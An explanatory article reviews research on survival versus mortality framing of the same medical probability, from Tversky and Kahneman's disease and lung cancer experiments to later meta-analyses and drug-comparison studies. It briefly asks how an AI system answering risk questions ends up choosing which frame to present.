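# Survival and mortality framing of the same probability, and who should choose the frame an AI system uses

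## What is the difference between a survival frame and a mortality frame?

A survival frame presents a risk as the chance of living or the share of people who live, while a mortality frame presents the same risk as the chance of dying or the share who die. For example, if 90 of every 100 patients are alive a month after an operation and 10 are dead, a surgeon can use those same figures to tell the next patient either "you have a 90% chance of surviving the month" or "you have a 10% chance of dying within the month".

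Psychologists have run experiments on pairs like this since the early 1980s, because people who read one sentence often judge or choose differently from people who read the other. They call the difference a framing effect. It matters to anyone who describes risks to others, which used to mean mostly doctors and officials and now includes AI systems that answer medical questions.

### The complement rule and what breaks it

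If every patient is either alive or dead when the period ends, then

P(death) = 1 − P(survival)

and a survival rate of 90% fixes the mortality rate at 10%. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, put this as a point of logic: 20% of patients die within five years if and only if 80% survive that long. They call two statements logically equivalent when the truth of either one entails the truth of the other. A patient who hears one number can get the other by subtraction, with no further facts about the operation.

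Subtracting a survival rate from 100% gives the mortality rate only if both rates cover the same patients over the same period, and each patient is counted as either alive or dead. Medical figures often fail to meet one of these conditions.

The period is the easiest to get wrong. *Perioperative quality indicators among neurosurgery patients*, a study of 1,142 cases at one hospital, found that nobody died during surgery, but 0.9% of patients had died by day 7, 2.5% by day 30 and 4.7% by day 90. The hospital could truthfully report 99.1% survival at day 7 and a critic 4.7% mortality at day 90, and the two figures would add up to 103.8% because they cover different periods. A count that stopped when patients left the hospital would have missed more than half of the deaths.

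Cancer survival and mortality rates usually describe different groups of people. A five-year survival rate is the share of people diagnosed with a cancer who are still alive five years after diagnosis. Its complement is the share of diagnosed people who die within those five years. A cancer mortality rate, as public health agencies normally use the term, counts deaths in a whole population, most of whom never had the disease. *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* gives an example of how survival can rise without anyone living longer. Two people develop cancer at 60 and die at 70. Screening finds one cancer at 63, so that patient counts as a five-year survivor. The other is diagnosed from symptoms at 66, so that patient does not. Screening also finds cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death, as *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer*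 points out, and each of these adds a survivor to the count.

Doctors and politicians have made this mistake. *Can facts trump unconditional trust?* cites a national survey of 412 US primary care physicians in which 76% wrongly took better five-year survival among screened patients as proof that the screening test saves lives. In 2007 Rudy Giuliani, then a presidential candidate, compared an 82% chance of surviving prostate cancer in the United States with 44% in England and blamed "socialized medicine" for the difference. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* attributes the gap to a screening programme that the United States had and Britain lacked.

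Sometimes there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose 80 of 100 patients recover fully, 10 live with a lasting disability and 10 die. "80% recover" and "10% die" are both true, but neither follows from the other. The same problem arises when deaths are counted by cause, because a cancer patient who dies of a heart attack has neither survived nor died of cancer.

In all these cases the two sentences state different facts, so it isn't surprising if people react to them differently. Different reactions are puzzling only when the two numbers are complements.

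### Attribute, risky-choice and goal framing

By the late 1990s, researchers had published many experiments on positive and negative wording, with rather contradictory results. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that the results conflicted because experimenters meant different things by "framing" and so were testing different mental processes. They sorted the experiments into three types.

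Attribute framing describes one feature of a single thing in either positive or negative terms, and the experimenter measures how favorably people rate it. In the stock example, people rate ground beef higher when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Describing a single treatment by its survival or mortality rate is also attribute framing. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a new treatment for a rare disease. One version says that 85% of patients survive for at least five years, and the other says that 15% die within five years. The standard finding is that positive wording gets higher ratings, so people rate the treatment higher when they read the survival rate.

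In risky-choice framing, the experimenter describes a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble in terms of either gains or losses, then measures how willing people are to take a risk.

Goal framing is about persuasion. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of a seatbelt campaign, which can stress the advantages of wearing a seatbelt or the disadvantages of not wearing one. The two messages describe different acts, so subtracting from 100 does not convert one into the other. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find very small and mostly insignificant effects of goal framing.

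Communication researchers use the word "frame" even more loosely, to mean any choice of emphasis. For example, one politician may present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act and another as a spending problem. Kühberger treats this usage separately because such frames are not equivalent.

### The 600-person disease problem

The most famous framing experiment tested risky choice, though people often cite it as if it settled what survival and mortality wording does. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group read the programs' outcomes as lives saved and another read them as lives lost.

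| Wording | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400, so the two sure programs are equivalent, and so are the two gambles. In each frame, the sure program and the gamble also have the same average result, because a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average. Yet the majority chose the sure program in the survival frame and the gamble in the mortality frame.

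Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. In this theory people value an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, the level against which they compare it, and each further life adds less than the one before. "Saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so that every survivor is a gain. "Die" sets it at no deaths, so that every death is a loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the felt size of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for sure then scores 14.1, against 8.2 for a one-in-three chance of saving 600, and the sure program wins. With deaths, 400 for sure weighs 20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 weighs 16.3, so the gamble hurts less. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which pushes in the same direction here.)

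Sher and McKenzie note that people are more likely to accept a single treatment when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate. A patient who hears "10% mortality" will therefore usually be less willing to accept an operation than one who hears "90% survival." In the disease problem, mortality wording makes people more willing to gamble, but that effect requires a choice between a sure option and a gamble, both described with the same wording. When there is only one treatment to judge, the wording changes people's overall impression of it.

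*Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2013) found framing effects in opposite directions. The study split 500 male undergraduates into ten groups and gave each group one problem, with answers on a six-point scale. In a hospital version of the disease problem, positive wording moved people toward the sure program (an average of 2.94, against 3.84 with negative wording, where 6 meant "surely" the gamble). Another problem, modeled on a 1982 experiment on lung cancer treatments, offered a choice between surgery, which half the patients survive and which leaves 40 of 100 alive after five years, and radiation, which kills nobody during treatment but leaves 20 alive. Positive wording moved people toward surgery, the option with the immediate danger (3.22 against 2.68, where 6 meant "surely" surgery). The shifts were modest and the participants were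 young men with nothing at stake, but anyone who extrapolated from the disease problem to the cancer problem would have predicted the wrong direction.

The disease problem also describes its options unequally. Its gambles state both possible outcomes, while its sure programs state only part of the result. For example, one says that 200 people will be saved but doesn't mention what happens to the other 400. McKenzie and colleagues recount that the framing effect disappeared when Kühberger added the missing information in a 1995 experiment. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, which covers 81 variants of the task, likewise concludes that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on which parts of the outcomes are stated. A single survival rate also leaves the death rate unstated, but it isn't paired with a more fully described option,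 so this mismatch doesn't arise.

People who are swayed by one type of frame do not seem especially likely to be swayed by the others. *A New Look at Framing Effects* (Levin, Gaeth and colleagues, 2002) tested 102 people on attribute, risky-choice and goal framing, using both wordings of each, in two sessions a week apart. Attribute and risky-choice framing had reliable effects and goal framing did not, and a person's score on one type was not significantly related to their score on another. With 102 people, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

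### Description invariance

Choosing differently under the two frames troubles decision theorists because it violates description invariance, the principle that a rational choice does not change when the same facts are described in different words. Tversky and Kahneman compare changing frames to viewing two mountains from different spots. The nearer mountain may look taller, but a sound observer does not conclude that the mountains' actual heights change with the viewpoint.

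Tversky and Kahneman's later article, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, ranks the assumptions behind the standard theory of rational choice by how hard each is to give up. Theorists had already dropped some of them because of conflicting evidence. A few had even dropped transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. None had dropped invariance, the rule that rewording the options should not change the choice, since the wording does not change who lives. Most theories did not even list invariance as an assumption, because they define an option by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, which makes "90% survive" and "10% die" the same option.

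Breaking the rule can also cost money. Tversky and Kahneman had 150 people make two choices side by side. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000; the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% chose the sure gain and the gamble on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the pairs already combined, all of them chose the better one.

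A person could satisfy invariance by first translating every risk into one standard form, such as by converting all mortality rates into survival rates. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people do something similar when they see, since a white circle viewed from an angle in dim light still looks white and round. People do not do this spontaneously with choices. Whether they should is disputed, and McKenzie and colleagues argue that invariance rests on assumptions that often fail.

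### Receiving a frame and choosing one

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated surgeon tells patients they have a 90% chance of survival, about 90% of them live. The surgeon would be equally well calibrated if she told the same patients they had a 10% chance of dying, so calibration gives no reason to choose one frame over the other.

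Description invariance requires listeners to respond the same way to equivalent descriptions, so it does not tell a speaker whether to use the survival frame or the mortality frame. Sher and McKenzie note in their entry that framing analyses usually judge listeners without looking at how speakers choose their words. That choice is easy to overlook in the laboratory, where the experimenter assigns frames at random, but in a clinic someone has to make it.

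An AI system can either receive a frame or choose one. If a user writes "this operation has a 10% mortality rate" and asks whether to go ahead, the user has chosen the frame, and a researcher can check whether the system's advice changes when the user writes "90% survival" instead. If the user asks how risky the operation is, the system has to choose the frame. A system could give identical advice under both wordings and still quote the survival rate to every patient who asks about the risk.

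## What did the 1982 lung cancer experiment find?

People who imagined having lung cancer chose surgery over radiation more often when they read how many patients live after each treatment than when they read how many die. In the best-known version of the problem, 82% chose surgery in the survival frame and 56% in the mortality frame. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, reported choices by 1,153 people, more than a third of them physicians. Their problem is still a standard medical example of framing, and researchers have since given it to OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

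### Early danger against longer life

Surgeons treat lung cancer by cutting out the tumor, and some patients die during or soon after the operation. In the experiment's figures, nobody dies during radiation treatment, but fewer patients are alive five years later than after surgery.

Four years earlier, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) had interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them "quite averse" to risking immediate death. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* (1982) describes their method as utility assessment, which measures how much each patient values different lengths of life. An interviewer might ask whether a patient would prefer five more years for certain or a gamble with equal chances of immediate death or fifteen more years. The gamble averages seven and a half years, so a patient who chooses the certain five gives up two and a half years on average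 to avoid the risk of immediate death.

When the researchers combined the patients' attitudes with survival data, they found that radiation was the better treatment for several of them, despite its lower five-year survival. So a patient can have good reasons for choosing either treatment, but those reasons don't depend on whether the doctor presents the odds as chances of survival or of death.

Tversky and Kahneman reprint the 1982 problem in their article on rational choice, with these outcomes for every 100 people treated:

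| Time | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| Five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Radiation has 10 more survivors than surgery at the end of treatment and 9 more after a year, but surgery has 12 more by five years.

Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, show how to reduce this to a simpler choice. First, sort each group of 100 patients by when they die. After surgery, 10 die during treatment, 22 more within the first year and 34 more by year five, which leaves 34 who live longer. After radiation the numbers are 0, 23, 55 and 22. The two lists match for 78 patients, and if those cancel out, 22 remain on each side. With surgery, 10 of the 22 die at once and 12 live past five years. With radiation,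 1 dies in the first year and 21 die between years one and five. (Bell and colleagues use slightly different figures, but the same 22 patients remain.)

The choice is therefore roughly whether to swap certain death between one and five years from now for an even chance of dying now or living more than five years. Bell and colleagues make this gamble slightly worse than surgery and the sure outcome slightly better than radiation, so by this reasoning anyone who still takes the gamble should choose surgery. Their imaginary patient, Ms Jones, takes it, but a patient whose first grandchild is due in the spring might not.

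### What the researchers varied

The participants were 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Those in the survival frame read only the "alive" figures, and those in the mortality frame read only the "dead" figures. Each pair of figures covers the same patients over the same period, so either can be calculated from the other.

The researchers also varied whether the treatments were named. Some participants chose between surgery and radiation, while others chose between two unnamed treatments with the same kinds of statistics.

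Finally, participants saw two kinds of data. Cumulative probabilities, like those in the table, count everyone who has died by a given date, so the 32 deaths by one year include the 10 from the operation. Life expectancy is the average number of years people live after treatment.

In all three groups, surgery was more attractive when participants knew it was surgery, when they saw life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities, and when they read about living instead of dying. Only the last result violates description invariance, because the other two changes altered the information participants had. Knowing the treatment was surgery let them use their existing beliefs about it, and life expectancy did not show them that one patient in ten dies almost immediately. Either difference could reasonably change a person's mind.

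### The percentages people cite

When the problem named both treatments, 18% of 247 people chose radiation in the survival frame and 44% of 336 chose it in the mortality frame. These widely cited percentages come from Tversky and Kahneman. The gap is 26 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 583 people are about half of the full sample, and the percentages combine patients, students and physicians.

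The other pair, 84% against 50%, is the share of physicians who chose surgery. *Puzzle*, a page on a statistics education website, credits it to Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The two pairs are easy to confuse because the first is the share of all participants who chose radiation. The share of all participants who chose surgery was 82% against 56%.

That fits with Tversky and Kahneman's remark that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among clinic patients, though they don't give separate percentages for each group. *Puzzle* also simplifies the problem by making it seem that physicians read only that one-month survival was 90% or that one-month mortality was 10%. In the problem Tversky and Kahneman reprint, people read three figures for each treatment.

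Bell and colleagues also report that when the radiation-like option was called only "treatment B", 37% chose it in the survival frame and 61% in the mortality frame. They cite a later chapter by McNeil, Pauker and Tversky that includes follow-up work, so these percentages may not come from the original participants. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that in 1982, overall, 75% chose surgery in the survival frame and 58% in the mortality frame. These figures probably include choices that people made from life expectancy, which favored surgery.

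| Source | Whose choices | Chose surgery, survival frame | Chose surgery, mortality frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | All groups, treatments named | 82% | 56% | 26 points |
| *Puzzle* | Physicians | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| Bell and colleagues | Treatments unnamed | 63% | 39% | 24 points |
| Macchi and Zulato | Overall | 75% | 58% | 17 points |

The gap between the frames is large in every row, but the mortality frame turned a majority for surgery into a majority against it only when the treatments were unnamed. When people knew the treatments' names, most chose surgery in the survival frame, and a smaller majority still chose it in the mortality frame. A large majority of physicians chose surgery in the survival frame, but physicians split evenly in the mortality frame.

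### Why 0 against 10 looks starker than 100 against 90

Surgery causes 10 immediate deaths per 100 patients, and radiation causes none. In the mortality frame, radiation lowers immediate deaths from 10% to 0%, while in the survival frame, it raises immediate survival from 90% to 100%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this advantage seems larger in the mortality frame, although both frames describe the same 10 people.

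Their explanation relies on the idea from prospect theory that a change matters less the further it is from the reference point. The step from 0 to 10 deaths starts at the reference point, while the step from 90 to 100 survivors is a long way from it.

The square-root rule from the disease problem can illustrate this if survivors are counted as gains from zero and deaths as losses from zero. The difference between 90 and 100 survivors is then 0.5, while the difference between 0 and 10 deaths is 3.2. At five years the pattern reverses, and surgery's advantage is larger in terms of survivors (1.1, for 34 versus 22) than in terms of deaths (0.7, for 66 versus 78).

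In the survival frame, surgery's advantage at five years feels about twice as large as radiation's advantage during treatment. In the mortality frame, radiation's early advantage feels more than four times as large as surgery's later one. The exact ratios come from using the square root as an example, but any curve that steadily flattens would shift them in the same direction. Someone who gave every life equal weight would see a difference of 10 lives at the start and 12 at the end in both frames, and would have no reason to change their choice.

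### Limits of the experiment

Participants only imagined having cancer, so they had nothing at stake. A real patient can ask questions, take time and talk to family, any of which might weaken the effect of the framing. The physicians imagined themselves as the patients, so their answers do not show what they would have recommended to someone else.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation emphasizes the deaths during treatment, but the wording also switched the one-year and five-year figures from survival to mortality. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of the three figures. It also had no neutral version of the probabilities, so it shows that the two frames produced different choices, but not which frame moved people away from what they would otherwise have chosen.

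A more serious problem is that some people may have misunderstood the mortality figures. Macchi and Zulato point out that a reader who sees 10, 32 and 66 deaths may add them together, which gives an impossible 108 deaths among 100 surgery patients. The same mistake gives 101 deaths after radiation, so surgery seems to kill more people in the long run when it actually kills fewer. Readers are unlikely to make this mistake with survival figures, since the 68 people alive after a year are obviously among the 90 who lived through the operation.

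Macchi and Zulato first repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan. In the survival frame, 81.3% chose surgery, compared with 20.0% in the mortality frame. Medical and statistics students showed the effect, as did students from other departments. Several participants complained that the deaths added up to more than 100.

They then tested 180 more students, giving half of them clearer wording. In the clearer mortality frame, 10 people die during surgery, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. With the original wording, 64.4% chose surgery in the survival frame and 22.2% in the mortality frame. With the clearer wording, the shares were 73.3% and 71.1%, so the framing effect almost disappeared.

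A third study gave 430 people online only the mortality frame. With the original wording, 17.0% chose surgery, compared with 68.5% when the problem described the deaths as "more" deaths and 59.1% when it listed deaths separately for each period. About half of those who read the original wording thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% for each of the clearer versions. Of those who chose radiation after reading the original wording, 45.3% gave its long-term benefit as their reason, even though surgery has better long-term results.

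This is strong evidence that misreading produced much of the effect in Milan, but how much it contributed in 1982 is less clear. The Milan students who read the original wording showed gaps of 61 and 42 points, far larger than the 26 points that Tversky and Kahneman report, so the mistake may have been more common among them. The test of the clearer wording was also small, with 45 people in each frame. Surgery was chosen by 33 people in one frame and 32 in the other, but a real gap of as much as 20 points could have gone undetected. Among earlier experiments that listed deaths by period, Macchi and Zulato report that Almashat and colleagues found a framing effect in 2008, while Tengs found none in 1987.

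Readers cannot make this mistake when a problem gives only one probability, such as the chance of dying within a month of an operation.

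## How large is the effect in later studies, and when does it shrink or reverse?

Later studies mostly find a smaller effect than the 1982 experiment did, and a few find none. The effect can also reverse. When people compare two drugs and the new one saves a few more lives per hundred, death rates make it look better than survival rates do.

In a 2003 review, Moxey and colleagues pooled the early experiments on surgery. People were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery in the survival frame as in the mortality frame (95% interval 1.39 to 1.64), according to *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2010), which reports the review's main result. At that ratio, if half of the people who read death rates choose surgery, about three quarters of those who read survival rates do. The 82% and 56% from the 1982 experiment give nearly the same ratio,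 1.46.

The interval is narrow, but the figure comes from only five comparisons in four studies. Some of the effect may come from readers misunderstanding the problem. When Macchi and Zulato reworded the lung cancer problem so that readers would not count the same deaths twice, the ratio in their experiment fell from 2.9 to 1.03.

Outside surgery, Moxey and colleagues found much less evidence of a framing effect. Five studies of immunization showed no significant effect overall. Eleven studies examined medication decisions, but only one reported the share of people who chose the treatment, and its result was inconclusive. Effects were also smaller in the better-designed studies and in those that observed actual decisions.

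In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2015) writes that the same review found no evidence of a framing effect for medication, for immunization or in real decisions. This is true for medication, but mainly because hardly anyone had published usable numbers. It overstates the result for real decisions, where the review found a smaller effect.

### Pooled effect sizes

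Most reviews that combine many kinds of experiment put the results on a common scale called d. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group vary. For a choice between two options, a d of 0.31 means that roughly 58% of one group and 42% of the other choose the same option.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) lists that same value for two older reviews. Kühberger (1998) pooled 136 results on risky-choice framing, and Piñon and Gambara (2005) pooled 230 results on risky-choice, attribute and goal framing. The original disease problem scores about 1.03 on a closely related scale, so the average effect in these reviews is less than a third as large.

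The framing effect in the disease problem replicates well. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes the problem twice. On a six-point scale where higher numbers favor the gamble, answers averaged 2.85 when people read about lives saved and 3.84 when they read about lives lost. In a later wave, the averages were 2.83 and 3.76. Kühberger found in 1995 that the effect vanished once both options were fully described, though *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, a recent replication, reports a clear but smaller effect even then.

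Attribute framing is closer to what a doctor does when quoting one survival rate, but the evidence on it is weaker. The most relevant review is *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words*, from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. It covers 35 studies of 16,342 people, with a search that ended in October 2007. Eleven of the studies measured whether positive or negative wording of the same attribute was more persuasive. The pooled difference was 0.07 in favor of positive wording, on the same scale as d.

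That estimate is close to zero, but its 95% interval runs from −0.23 to 0.37, so the data are also compatible with the 0.31 of the older reviews. Cochrane graded the evidence as low quality and found differences between studies that it could not explain. If positive wording makes a treatment more appealing in some studies and less appealing in others, the average effect can be close to zero even though wording influenced people in every study.

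Publication bias, by contrast, tends to make reviews of published work overstate the effect, because journals are more likely to print striking results than dull ones. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants on how people judge moral choices described in positive terms, such as lives saved, or negative ones, such as lives lost. When different people read each version, the effect size (d) was 0.50, but it fell to 0.22 after a statistical correction for publication bias. Judging whether an act is right differs from deciding whether to have an operation, so 0.22 isn't an estimate for patients, but the drop does suggest treating uncorrected averages with some suspicion.

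Freling, Vincent and Henard (2014), in *When not to accentuate the positive*, pooled 107 articles on attribute framing and criticized the field for studying mostly the content of messages, with too little theory. Query theory has since produced a testable prediction. It holds that people choose by asking themselves a series of questions about their reasons, and that earlier questions carry more weight. If so, a frame works partly by changing which reasons people consider first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that changing the order in which people consider their reasons cut the effect of framing on choice from a d of 0.92 to 0.39. The experiments cover several kinds of decision, many of them unrelated to medicine, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the effect depends on what people think about first.

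### When death rates make a treatment look better

Death rates usually make people less willing to have an operation. But in *Doctors and Patients’ Susceptibility to Framing Bias*, Perneger and Agoritsas (2011) found that death rates made treatment more appealing when the numbers described what a drug achieves.

Researchers surveyed 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalized patients by mail. Everyone read about an imaginary trial in which a new drug kept more patients alive than an old one but caused more side effects. Some people read survival rates, some read death rates, and some read only that the new drug reduced mortality by a third. A fourth group read all three. The researchers counted how many people in each group rated the new drug as more effective.

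| What people read | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Patients who did | Odds ratio, compared with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% | 0.45 |
| Mortality: 4% with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% | 0.89 |
| Mortality reduced by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% | 4.40 |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% | 1 |

The odds here are the share of people who rated the new drug more effective divided by the share who did not. They were about 2.3 to 1 among doctors who read everything and about 1.1 to 1, less than half as high, among doctors who read only survival rates. With patients included, the odds ratio for the survival frame was 0.45. For the mortality frame it was 0.89, close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference.

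An example shows why this happens. Suppose a new treatment raises survival from 90% to 95%. Five more people in every hundred live, an increase of about 6% over the 90 who would have lived anyway, which sounds minor. The same treatment lowers mortality from 10% to 5%, so it prevents half of the deaths. Under the square-root rule used earlier to illustrate prospect theory, going from 90 to 95 survivors is worth 0.26, and going from 10 to 5 deaths is worth 0.93, more than three times as much.

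Tversky and Kahneman explained the lung cancer results in the same way, but there the small numbers counted against surgery. In the drug survey, the small numbers, 4 and 6, counted in favor of the new drug. Death rates favored whichever option had fewer deaths in the comparison that stood out. So a surgeon who says "10% of patients die" and a drug company that says "our drug cuts deaths from 6% to 4%" both use the mortality frame, but the surgeon will tend to discourage patients and the drug company will tend to encourage them.

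For very lethal diseases, the pattern should flip again, and survival rates should make a treatment look more impressive. For example, a treatment that raises survival from 5% to 10% doubles the number of survivors but lowers mortality only from 95% to 90%. The drug survey did not cover a disease like this, so this is only a prediction from the explanation.

Survival and mortality rates are complements, but the third wording, "reduced by a third", gives only the relative change. A fall from 6% to 4% is a reduction by a third, and so is a fall from 0.6% to 0.4%, which would save a tenth as many people. Readers who see only the fraction can't tell which it is, and about nine in ten of them rated the drug more effective.

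Perneger and Agoritsas conclude that absolute risks, the actual rates for each drug, are the least biased format. Their figures support this for death rates but not for survival rates. The comparison with "all three" also favors the mortality frame somewhat, because two of the three statements in that version were about deaths, so its readers would naturally answer more like people who read death rates. Oddly, nearly half of those who read the survival rates did not rate the new drug as more effective, even though 96% is more than 94%. They may have thought a two-point difference too small to count, but more people rated the new drug as more effective when the same difference was given as death rates.

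Medical training made no detectable difference. According to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients*, the researchers had expected doctors to work out the death rate when they saw the survival rate. The results suggest that most did not, or that doing so had little influence on their answers.

### The blood pressure trial

Carling and colleagues tested people's decisions about whether to take a drug, rather than their ratings of it. They recruited volunteers through an appeal on a weekly health program on Norwegian television. On a website, the volunteers imagined being a healthy 40-year-old man whose doctor has just told him that he has high blood pressure. Of every 1,000 such men, 70 develop serious heart or blood vessel disease within ten years without medication, compared with 56 with it.

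One group read how many people in 1,000 would get the disease, 70 without the drug and 56 with it. A second group read how many would avoid it, 930 without the drug and 944 with it. Both wordings describe the same risks, though of illness rather than death. In the first group, 66.4% said they would take the drug, compared with 55.9% in the second. After adjusting for how much people cared about the drug's benefits and drawbacks, the odds of saying they would take it were 0.63 times as high in the second group as in the first.

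Carling and colleagues had noted that prospect theory, as researchers usually apply it to prevention, predicts the reverse, that people should prefer the safe, preventive option when they read about gains. They suggest the same explanation that fits the drug survey, which is that fourteen people are a fifth of the 70 who would fall ill but only a small addition to the 930 who would stay well.

Volunteers in the trial first rated how important it was to avoid the disease, the side effects and the inconvenience of treatment. For someone in the middle of the range of ratings, wording changed the predicted chance of taking the drug from 57% to 69%. Moving from the lower quarter of the range to the upper quarter changed that chance by about 18 percentage points with positive wording and 22 with negative wording, so wording had more than half as much effect as a sizeable difference in what people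 wanted.

Afterwards, everyone saw all the versions plus more details about high blood pressure and its treatment, and decided again. Only 46.9% now chose the drug. Choices under the positive wording were therefore closer to the informed decision, whereas in the drug survey the mortality frame was closer to full information. The two studies used different standards. The drug survey was about whether a drug works better, while this study was about whether taking one is worth the trouble. A frame that makes a small benefit easy to notice can help people judge the first but lead them to overestimate the benefit when they judge the second.

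These percentages are not fully reliable. More than half of the people who started the survey did not finish it. Those who did were unusually well educated, and most were women imagining they were a 40-year-old man. Participants also received extra information with the second decision, so their answers can't show what they would have chosen after seeing both wordings alone. But volunteers were randomly assigned to the wordings, so the difference between the two groups is hard to explain by anything other than the wording.

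*Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a 2010 experiment by Zikmund that compared two pictures of the likely results of breast cancer treatment. One showed only survivors, and the other also showed deaths and causes of death. People who saw only survivors were less likely to prefer adding chemotherapy to hormonal therapy. The second picture contained more information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of framing, but the result fits the idea that survival figures can make an extra benefit hard to see.

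### Studies that found little or no effect

Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues (2020), in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, tested wording in the kind of document patients might read. They gave 91 first-year medical students in Croatia three short summaries of medical evidence. Half read sentences such as "The treatment was effective for 4 out of 10 people", and the other half read that it was ineffective for 6 out of 10.

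The students then rated how effective the treatments were, whether they would want their family doctor to offer them, and whether they would use them. The researchers found no difference between the two wordings on any of these questions, though all three average ratings were slightly higher with the negative wording. On scales from 3 to 30, effectiveness averaged 15.8 with positive wording and 17.3 with negative wording, and readiness to use the treatments averaged 16.6 and 17.1.

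With 91 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had calculated that they needed only 24 participants because they were looking for a difference of two points on a ten-point scale, which is very large compared with the pooled results. But for perceived effectiveness, the 95% interval includes an advantage of at most about a third of a point for positive wording, out of a range of 27, so any framing effect in the usual direction was tiny in this group.

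Two features of the summaries may have weakened the effect. Each ran to several hundred words and covered side effects and the quality of the evidence, so the reworded sentences were a small part of what students read. The numbers were also close to even. A frame that relies on one number looking small should have less effect when the numbers are four and six than when they are 4% and 96%.

The effect may also depend on whether people rely on figures or personal experience. The review of communication with cancer patients describes a 2011 study by Woodhead in which people chose between surgery and radiation. The study grouped them by which of the two they mainly relied on. Those who relied on the figures chose surgery more often when they read survival rates. Someone who has watched a relative go through radiation may pay less attention to any percentage, however a doctor words it. The study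 did not assign people to a way of deciding, so other differences between the groups could also have contributed to the result.

### Costs and consequences

Nearly all of these experiments asked people what they would do, which leaves open whether a frame makes anyone worse off. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for studies showing that people are harmed by breaking rules of consistency, including description invariance. They conclude that there is "little evidence" of such harm, and that where it does occur people tend to learn to avoid it. Latest Thinking's *Does Logically Incoherent Decision-Making Really Have Negative Consequences?* illustrates the argument with a surgical patient who reacts differently to a 90% success rate and a 10% failure rate. The patient is inconsistent, but that alone does not show that the patient loses anything.

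The best evidence from Arkes and colleagues concerns other kinds of inconsistency. For example, someone may choose one lottery ticket over another and yet set a higher selling price on the ticket they rejected. A trader could exploit this by buying and selling the two tickets in turn. Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on this and related reversals, but only four tested whether people lost anything because of them. In one of the four, about a third of choices were inconsistent at first, but fewer than 5% were inconsistent after nine rounds of trading.

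Here "little evidence" mostly means that few researchers looked. The people who learned were also helped by making the same kind of choice repeatedly and seeing their losses each time. But a patient usually decides about a major operation once, and if she declines it because she heard the death rate, she will never find out how she would have fared with the surgery.

The blood pressure trial comes closer to measuring harm, because it checked whether people stood by their first decision. The wording affected how many people chose the drug at first, but it made little difference to how many of them later changed their minds. Among those who had chosen the drug, 37% of the people who had read how many fall ill changed their minds once they saw all the information, compared with 36% of those who had read how many stay well. Both groups probably did so because they had known too little about the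 treatment when they first decided.

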